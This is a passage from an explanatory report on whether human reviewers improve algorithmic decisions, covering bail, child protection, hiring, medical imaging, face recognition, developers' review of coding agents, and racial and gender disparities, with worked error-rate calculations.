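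Extra information helps only judges who know which parts of it to use. The study covered 62 judges, and 10% of them is about six people, so their habits suggest what might work but don't establish it. The selective labels problem would also make it hard for a court to identify such judges among its own.

### Child protection, hiring and X-rays

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with American child protection workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, they report that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the workers could see an algorithm's risk score. But the workers' decisions did not match the score more closely than decisions made without it. The score may have helped by covering the family's recorded history, which left the workers free to concentrate on what the caller had reported. If so, how often people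 agree with a tool is a poor measure of whether it helps them.

This result differs from Wisconsin's, perhaps partly because the two kinds of decision can achieve different things. An investigation can remove a child from danger, while bail in Dane County seems to have changed the behaviour of very few defendants. The child protection workers also discussed cases in teams, which may have given them more opportunity than a judge has in a bail hearing to combine the score with other facts.

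*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs, where workers often leave within months. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often passed over green applicants for yellow ones ended up with employees who left sooner.

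If the managers had good private knowledge about applicants and were using it, those who made more exceptions should have done at least as well as the others. The researchers concluded that many exceptions reflected mistakes or bias. However, they could observe only people the firms had hired, and managers may care about more than how long people stay.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), about 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw a confident prediction and less accurate when they saw an uncertain one.

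The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same image. A second reader who notices the same shadow adds less information than a blood test would. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that unless radiologists could unlearn these habits, it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. This would also save radiologists time, but a hospital would need a reliable way to decide which cases to give to each.

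### When the pair beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between given options, such as diagnoses or forecasts. The results were more favourable in tasks where people created something, such as a text, but there were far fewer of these experiments.

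A person and an AI working together generally did better than either alone when the person was the more accurate of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. In another, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. One reason may be that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

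Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but a newer one fits the pattern. In the 2026 dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, either the doctor or the language model, but not both, was right at first in 219 cases. After seeing the model's advice, the doctors got 141 of these cases right. They would have gotten 171 right if they had always copied the model's answer.

An agency may have good reason to keep people involved even when a tool is more accurate. The experiments have known answers and usually count all errors alike, while a benefits office may care much more about refusing an honest claimant than about paying a dishonest one. A meta-analysis of accuracy also leaves out other reasons for involving a person, such as having someone take responsibility for the decision and giving those affected a chance to be heard. But an agency that adds a person to reduce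 errors should first check how accurate its staff are alone. Staff who are much worse than the tool will probably make its decisions less accurate.

### Why courts and laboratories seem to disagree

In some laboratory experiments, people accept advice that is plainly wrong. Judges, however, often override risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. They add that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias.

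Part of the disagreement comes from the type of task rather than the laboratory setting. Algorithmic advice also has little influence in experiments where laypeople predict reoffending. Participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's. The most striking cases of over-reliance involve gauges and medical scans, where people may reasonably expect a machine to detect something they have missed, whereas most people have their own opinions about which criminals will reoffend.

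Judges also have more reasons to resist a tool's advice than a student in a simulated cockpit does. They hear facts that the tool doesn't use, they have years of experience, and their office gives them the right to disagree. A caseworker with a heavy workload and a supervisor who asks about every override may behave differently, so evidence from a few American courts is a weak basis for predicting her decisions.

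Laboratory and court studies also measure different things. Laboratory researchers insert wrong advice and count how often people accept it. The selective labels problem prevents such a count in court, so a judge could override many recommendations and still accept too many bad ones. The Wisconsin results are consistent with this. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge demanded it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it, although the PSA recommended cash bail too readily if both errors count equally. Some of the extra demands may have been justified, but some could also reflect over-reliance, which the small overall effect can't rule out.

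## Can a human reviewer catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A reviewer has to decide whether an existing output is wrong, which is a narrower task than that of a judge who weighs a score alongside other information. The EDPS thinks that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Whether a reviewer prevents them depends on how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and on how many outputs are wrong.

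### Review as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying human review with signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The reviewer's *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs she overturns, and her *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs she overturns.

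Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who overturns everything has a hit rate of 100%. *Sensitivity* combines the two:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A reviewer who overturns 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones therefore has a sensitivity of about 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8. A reviewer who overturns the same share of each has a sensitivity of 0, because she can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

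*Response bias* is how readily a reviewer overturns an output, given the same evidence that something is wrong. The usual measure is

$$c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

which is positive for people who need a lot of convincing. A reviewer can change her bias without getting any better at spotting errors. If the one above became so cautious that she overturned only one correct output in 1,000, her sensitivity would still be 1.8, but she would catch only about 10% of the wrong outputs.

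Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. Someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no way to tell which outputs the reviewer should have overturned.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose that each case has two possible outcomes and that overturning an output replaces one with the other. Overturning a wrong output then corrects it, and overturning a correct one creates a new error. If a share e of the outputs is wrong, the reviewer corrects a share eH of all outputs and spoils a share (1 − e)F. She reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more than she spoils:

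$$eH>(1-e)F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{H}{F}>\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer has to be more selective when errors are rarer.

In the example of a thousand claims, the tool's wrong outputs are the 95 honest claims it flagged and the 10 frauds it missed. The reviewer with H = 0.7 and F = 0.1 has an H/F ratio of 7.

| | Flagged claims | Unflagged claims |
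|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 95 of 135 | 10 of 865 |
| H/F needed to break even | 0.42 | 85.5 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 66.5 | 7 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 4 | 85.5 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 32.5 | 88.5 |

The same person removes about two-thirds of the errors among the flagged claims but increases those among the unflagged claims almost ninefold. If she reviewed all 1,000 claims, total errors would rise from 105 to 121.

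Her success with the flagged claims is less impressive than it looks. The break-even ratio there is below 1, so overturning flags at random would also reduce errors. Clearing all 135 claimants without opening a file would leave only 40 mistakes, compared with her 32.5. To learn whether its reviewers have any skill, an agency should compare them with a policy of clearing every flagged claimant, as well as with the tool.

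She could wrongly refuse fewer of the unflagged claims by being more cautious about overturning the tool. If she overturned only one correct output in 1,000, she would catch one of the ten frauds and wrongly refuse about one honest claimant, which would hardly justify reading 865 files. An agency may still want to check a random sample of these files to learn how much fraud the tool misses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of people who take advice from an AI. A tendency to accept the AI's advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

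### When one mistake is worse than the other

The rule changes if the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Let C<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place and C<sub>spoil</sub> the cost of overturning a correct one. Review is then worthwhile only if

$$\frac{H}{F}>\frac{1-e}{e}\times\frac{C_{\text{spoil}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If refusing an honest claimant is five times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the ratio a reviewer needs for flagged claims falls from 0.42 to 0.08, because wrong flags are the worse mistakes. For unflagged claims it rises from 85.5 to about 428, because overturning a correct output there means refusing an honest person.

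A hospital may have the opposite priorities. Suppose the 865 unflagged cases were scans that an algorithm had passed as clear, and 10 of them showed a tumour. The reviewer with a ratio of 7 would be worth having if missing a tumour were more than about 12 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, and many doctors would accept that it is. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that physicians typically treat the two errors differently because the consequences differ.

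The total number of errors does not show such differences. A second reviewer who overturns 80% of the wrong flags and 34% of the right ones also leaves about 32 or 33 mistakes among the flagged claims, but she refuses 19 honest claimants, compared with 28 or 29 for the first reviewer, and pays about 14 frauds rather than 4. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about experiments on AI assistance, where researchers often report accuracy and agreement with the AI but not how much evidence people wanted before they decided.

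### Large errors that reviewers left alone

In autumn 2021, Sele and Chugunova had 292 students at ETH Zurich predict other people's results in a maths test from short personal profiles. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some could then adjust it. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, reports that participants were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large than when it was small. Their adjustments to the worst estimates also tended to be smaller. Overall, adjusting made the predictions less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates.

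Being allowed to adjust the estimates still made participants more confident in their predictions. It also raised the share who preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human from 66% to 73%.

The largest errors may have remained because the participants had no information about the students beyond their profiles. If a profile describes a strong student who then does badly in the test, the model's estimate will be far too high, but it will look sensible to anybody who reads the same profile.

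*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the exercise deserved an 8 or, in another version, a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI system.

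When the work deserved an 8 but the original grade was a 5, the teachers' own grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade on average if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from the AI. In a regression, the difference was 0.3 points, which made the gap 22% larger for the AI. When the original grade was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or the AI. Nearly half of the three-point error remained even when teachers thought a colleague had made it, so their deference to the AI was only a small part of the problem. However, each teacher reviewed a single invented exercise in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and might take more care with a real pupil.

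Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers notice that a system is breaking down. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they recruited 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90% in the first ten cases to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the last ten.

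Participants were right in 81% of the first ten cases, less often than the AI was. That fits the break-even rule, because when only one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one to match the AI's accuracy. In the last ten cases, every override was a correction, but participants still followed the AI 42% of the time and did worse than people working alone. Half of the participants had classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and these unassisted answers did not get worse over the experiment.

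Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen before their trust in the AI did. A real AI system might decline more slowly or less evenly than this one, and a doctor at a bedside would know more about the patient. In the last ten cases the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong image, so it isn't clear how much the mismatch contributed to the mistakes.

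### Child protection workers with a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a technical fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to score reports of possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will need to leave home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that the fault had caused the tool to receive some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's recorded history, so workers had seen some incorrect scores.

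De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores up to December 2017 and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports that the tool had scored between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones and 15% of the rest. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to have it investigated whatever score they saw.

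Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 34% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. At these rates, most of their overrides would have removed a wrong label only if at least about 40% of the labels were wrong. The true share was probably lower, since most scores were correct or nearly so, which means that most overrides probably removed a correctly calculated label. But such an override isn't necessarily a mistake. The county wanted workers to consider what the caller had said, and a family that is high-risk on paper may have had a visit last week.

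The workers could do this because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They may have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

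### Faces that look the same to everybody

Face recognition software compares two photographs and declares a match if their similarity score is above a threshold. A *false match* occurs when it accepts photographs of two different people. Operators can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but those that remain are the pairs that look most alike.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people spot false matches, using the most similar ones made by four commercial algorithms at three ranges of settings. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of different people and three of the same person. In the table, the middle figure for missed false matches is calculated from the published sensitivity.

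| Security setting (false matches per comparison of different people) | Sensitivity, d' | False matches that reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 1.81 | 8.5% |
| Medium (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 1.70 | about 10% |
| Higher (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million) | 1.24 | 21% |

The share of errors that reviewers detected fell from 91.5% to 79%, so the share they missed more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly describes this as detection rates falling by more than half.

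A strict setting is still safer. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons would make 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would miss about 90. At one per 100,000, the algorithm would make ten, and reviewers would miss two or three. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches at the strict setting because the software has already removed the easy ones.

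The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches. At the strictest settings, they would therefore reduce total errors only if at least about 30% of the matches they reviewed were false. The 30% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the genuine pairs with the lowest similarity scores, counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, and showed each volunteer three times as many false matches as genuine ones, which may have encouraged suspicion. At a border, letting an impostor through is also worse than wrongly rejecting a genuine traveller, who may need only a second check.

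But the volunteers never saw the algorithm's result. Experiments on automation bias suggest that staff may be more reluctant to reject a match when they know the software has flagged it. The photographs were also of better quality than many that staff will see at work.

How many mistakes reviewers catch also depends on the software. At the strictest settings, reviewers missed about 17% of the false matches made by two of the four algorithms and about 29% of those made by a third, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. An agency that buys software on its accuracy alone could end up with errors its staff can't spot.

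### Rare errors, shared data and little time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks detection into steps. The reviewer must have access to some sign of the error, notice it and interpret it correctly. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act on it.

A reviewer who works from the same data as the algorithm often fails to notice its mistakes. The ETH students had only the profiles. Similarly, a caseworker who checks a flag against the agency's database will be misled if the claimant's address is wrong there. The Allegheny workers did better with a telephone call and a second set of records. Some errors can't be detected from any single case. If a tool gradually becomes less accurate for one group of people, each output may look reasonable, and only somebody who examines many cases together will see the pattern.

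Rare errors are hard to notice because people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring. A reviewer also has to be more selective as the algorithm improves. To correct more errors than she introduces, she must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one when 10% of outputs are wrong, and more than 99 times as likely when 1% are. If the remaining errors are also the least obvious ones, as in face recognition, it becomes harder for her to be that selective.

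Time limits how many outputs she can check. With one working day of seven and a half hours for the 135 flagged claims, she has three minutes and 20 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 45. If she accepts the tool's output for the other 90, her hit rate falls from 70% to 23%, and she clears about 22 honest claimants instead of 66. Her false-alarm rate falls in proportion, so the review still does more good than harm, but most of the wrong flags remain. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make this worse with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

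### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer usually has to be able to do a task herself to overturn an algorithm's output, and people who stop practising may lose that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

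This was an observational study, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors find adenomas without AI, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes. But a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas will presumably also be worse at noticing when the AI misses one.

The heart-sound experiment was too short to show a loss of skill, and participants' unassisted accuracy held steady. But their confidence fell, and a reviewer who doubts her own correct answer may defer to the algorithm just as easily as one who has forgotten how to reach it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not say whether new call workers who had never done the job without a score would have caught the same errors.

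### How developers check the work of software agents

In most of these tests, people judged one output at a time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied how review works when the output is a large piece of software. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents, programs that plan and carry out coding tasks by themselves. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

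The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They gave it standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large tasks into small ones that were easier to test. They rarely watched it work, probably because small tasks finished quickly. One developer tried to correct an agent partway through a task, but the correction didn't work and he had to start again.

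The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

Many developers therefore took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code for anything odd, or relied on automated tests and read the code closely only where a test failed. Tests are a reasonable way to save time if they cover what the software is supposed to do. But if the agent misinterprets the task and also writes the tests, the code and the tests can contain the same error. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is good evidence only if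 the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

How carefully developers checked their agents' work depended on what could go wrong. One who worked on part of a larger system said he read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. These are the developers' own accounts, and the researchers did not measure how many errors they caught. The developers were also experienced users, worked at well-resourced companies and mostly gave their agents small tasks, so people with less experience or longer tasks may find review harder.

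Even reviewers who read all the code may catch few mistakes if they lack the necessary knowledge. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had read all of the agent's code and that the lines "looked legit", but admitted that he was no judge of Go.

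## Does human judgement reduce discrimination or add to it?

A reviewer can catch many of a tool's mistakes and still leave one group worse off if she catches fewer of the mistakes that affect that group. Operators can also treat people unequally when the tool gives them the same output. As *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) points out, a risk score is often only one input to a human expert's decision. Testing the score for fairness therefore doesn't show that the decisions are fair.

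### Fair scores and fair decisions

A risk score can be fair in several senses. It can be calibrated for each group, so that a 30% risk means the same for Black and white defendants, or it can make errors at the same rate in each group. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair in the second sense, because it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants.

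When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool usually can't pass every test of fairness. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, but only 200 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, a tool catches 75% of the reoffenders and 60% of its flags are right. In group A it must flag 375 reoffenders and 250 others, which is half of the people who would not have reoffended. In group B it flags 150 reoffenders and 100 others, or one in eight of those who would not have reoffended. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged in group A.

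Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of 11 studies of American pretrial tools. The review found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that tests based on error rates might have given different results.

Even a tool that treats two groups identically can lead to unequal decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and a tool recommends interviewing 300 of each. Recruiters can turn down applicants it recommends and interview applicants it doesn't.

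| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for interview | 300 | 300 |
| Recommended, but recruiters reject them | 60 | 105 |
| Not recommended, but recruiters interview them | 90 | 45 |
| Total overrides | 150 | 150 |
| Interviewed | 330 | 240 |

The recruiters interview 33% of the men and 24% of the women. They override the recommendation for 35% of recommended women but 20% of recommended men, which accounts for half of the nine-point gap. The other half arises because they rescue fewer of the women whom the tool passed over. In general, if the tool recommends a share *r* of each group, recruiters drop a share *d* of those people and add a share *a* of the rest, then

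$$\text{gap}=r\,(d_{\text{women}}-d_{\text{men}})+(1-r)\,(a_{\text{men}}-a_{\text{women}})$$

The recruiters overrode the tool 150 times for each sex, so an employer that tracked only how often they disagreed with it would find nothing wrong. The sexes differed in how often an override helped or hurt the candidate.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the recruiters were prejudiced. They may have seen references or work samples that the tool lacked, and these may have favoured the men. To find out, the employer would have to compare men and women with similar files, or check how the people it hired performed in the job.

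### When people respond unequally to the same score

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, laypeople predicting whether defendants would reoffend responded to an algorithm's estimates differently depending on the defendant's race. Estimates higher than their own influenced them more when the defendant was Black, and lower estimates influenced them more when the defendant was white. For example, suppose someone puts two defendants' risk at 40% and the algorithm puts both at 60%. If she gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.6 for the Black defendant and 0.4 for the white one, her final estimates are 52% and 48%.

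Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the algorithm's estimate nevertheless reduced false positives for both groups, and that the unequal effect appeared among high-risk defendants. Advice can therefore help both groups but help one more. The participants had no courtroom experience and their decisions sent nobody to jail, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it happens in court.

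Albright found a similar pattern among real judges in her earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). When Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail, judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

She also found that judges in counties with a larger white population changed their decisions more after the law. This can widen a gap across the state even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a state has two counties, and judges in both used to release 30% of defendants of each race without money bail. After the law, the rate for each race rises to 60% in the first county and 40% in the second. If 80% of the state's white defendants appear in the first county and 80% of its Black defendants in the second, the statewide release rate becomes 56% for white defendants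 and 44% for Black defendants, a gap of 12 percentage points where there was none before.

These two causes need different remedies. Training judges to apply the recommendation evenly might close a gap within a courtroom but would do little about differences between counties. Albright could identify similar defendants only from what the records contain, and judges may have known relevant facts that the records left out.

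Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' overrides of the Virginia tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this may reflect bias against an out-group. But the judges' leniency towards young people may have helped Black defendants more than white defendants, who tend to be older in American criminal data. Some overrides could therefore have widened the racial gap while others by the same judges narrowed it.

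The wider evidence from courts is less alarming. Lawson and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed 21 articles and found little sign that risk tools affect racial or ethnic groups differently, though few of the studies were high quality. The Wisconsin trial's null result also held across race and gender. Particular judges could still treat groups unequally even if the average effect is near zero.

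### Did child protection workers correct the tool?

The best-known evidence that people can reduce a tool's disparities comes from Allegheny County's child protection call workers. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, and found smaller racial disparities in the workers' decisions.

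In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of the data were unsuitable, partly because one child could appear under several identifiers, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated all of the calculations. The corrected investigation rates are:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
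|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, simulated | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. But their gap was already small before the county introduced the tool, and it shrank by only 0.7 points afterwards. The title is therefore accurate if the comparison is with what the tool would have decided alone, but the workers didn't greatly reduce the disparity that families actually faced.

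The simulated policy would investigate every child whom the tool labels high risk, or 58% of all children in the data, but this is only one way to automate the decision. The county attached its "mandatory" label to a smaller group, which included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. Investigating only that group would produce a gap of 11.7 percentage points, smaller than in the first simulation. But Black children would then be 1.56 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.36 times under the broader policy. The ratio under the workers' decisions was 1.16, so the tool alone looks more unequal at either threshold.

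Another reading is that the tool helped reduce disparities. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated it for the county in 2019 by comparing periods before and after its introduction, and found that racial disparities had fallen. That finding is compatible with the claim that workers' decisions were less unequal than the tool's alone would have been, since a tool can improve people's decisions without deciding well by itself. However, the gap in raw rates hardly fell in the corrected data.

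The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but the corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data cannot show which was more accurate. Both analyses measured accuracy by the outcome the tool was built to predict, whether a child later goes into foster care, and an investigation can itself affect that outcome. The workers also told the researchers that they were not trying to predict foster care. A caseworker may decline to investigate because a visit seems unlikely to help, rather than because the child seems unlikely to be removed.

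Equal investigation rates would not show that decisions were fair either. An investigation can protect a child or put a family through a distressing intrusion, so fairness depends on which children needed one.

A tool can also reduce racial disparities in workers' decisions. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial of 4,681 children, workers who could not see the score investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with similar scores. Workers who could see it investigated both groups of children at similar rates.

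Only 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The trial was also too small to rule out that fewer investigations put some Black children at greater risk, although Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm. Their simulations suggest that workers protected Hispanic and low-income children from the extra investigations that a score-only rule would have caused. The tool and the workers seem to have had different biases, so each could correct for the other's.

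### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminating system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether professionals would correct a system that favoured one sex and nationality. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, began in February 2023 by recruiting 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. In a second task, each received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

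The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality alongside age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left gender and nationality out. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality prevents a model from marking an applicant down directly for being a woman or an Italian, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, since income can still carry information about gender.

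Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on the real performance of an applicant they had chosen. The researchers told those with a system whether it took account of gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

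The professionals did not reliably correct the generic system. Without AI, they tended to choose women over men, mainly because of the recruiters' choices. This preference disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system, it became a preference for men, according to the conference paper on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The longer report's summary agrees, but its detailed results describe a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male professionals.

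The results on nationality are clearer. The generic system's biased recommendations made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the effect was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. The fair system ignored nationality, but it did not remove German professionals' existing preference for German applicants.

Professionals who had said before making any choices that they preferred female or Italian applicants chose them more often. But these preferences had about the same influence with either system as without one. The experiment therefore doesn't support the fear that people use a fair system to discriminate more precisely.

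Even when the system's preference was strongest, professionals chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. This weak influence could still change which group was favoured, because the professionals' original preferences were also fairly weak. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a person, so the result shows low reliance rather than a dislike of algorithms in particular.

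The professionals also gave up money by disregarding the advice.

| Average result | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid to lenders, in units | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| If lenders had followed every recommendation | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If recruiters had followed every recommendation | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

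Without AI, the professionals did no better than choosing at random. The generic system's recommendations were the most profitable, so an employer or bank that cares only about results might prefer that system even though it discriminates. However, the researchers built the models from the same applicants the professionals later judged and did not test the models on a separate group, so the models' advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants.

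Telling people about a system's bias did not make them recognise it. Professionals who used the fair system rated it no fairer than others rated the generic system. People who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than the others did. In interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants staff to resist discriminatory advice may therefore have to tell them so explicitly.

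The experiment measured applicants' performance by how they added numbers or repaid money in a game, and the professionals never met them. A recruiter who expects to work with the person she hires might think harder about the choice, or rely more on how similar the person is to her. Other experiments do find that people copy an AI's bias. In a University of Washington laboratory study described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' hiring decisions reflected the bias in the AI's recommendations, though less so if they had first taken a test designed to detect unconscious bias.

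### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, is one of the first laws to require bias audits of hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it tested by an independent auditor at least once a year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using it. The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability.

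The main measure is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects or classifies people, this is

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

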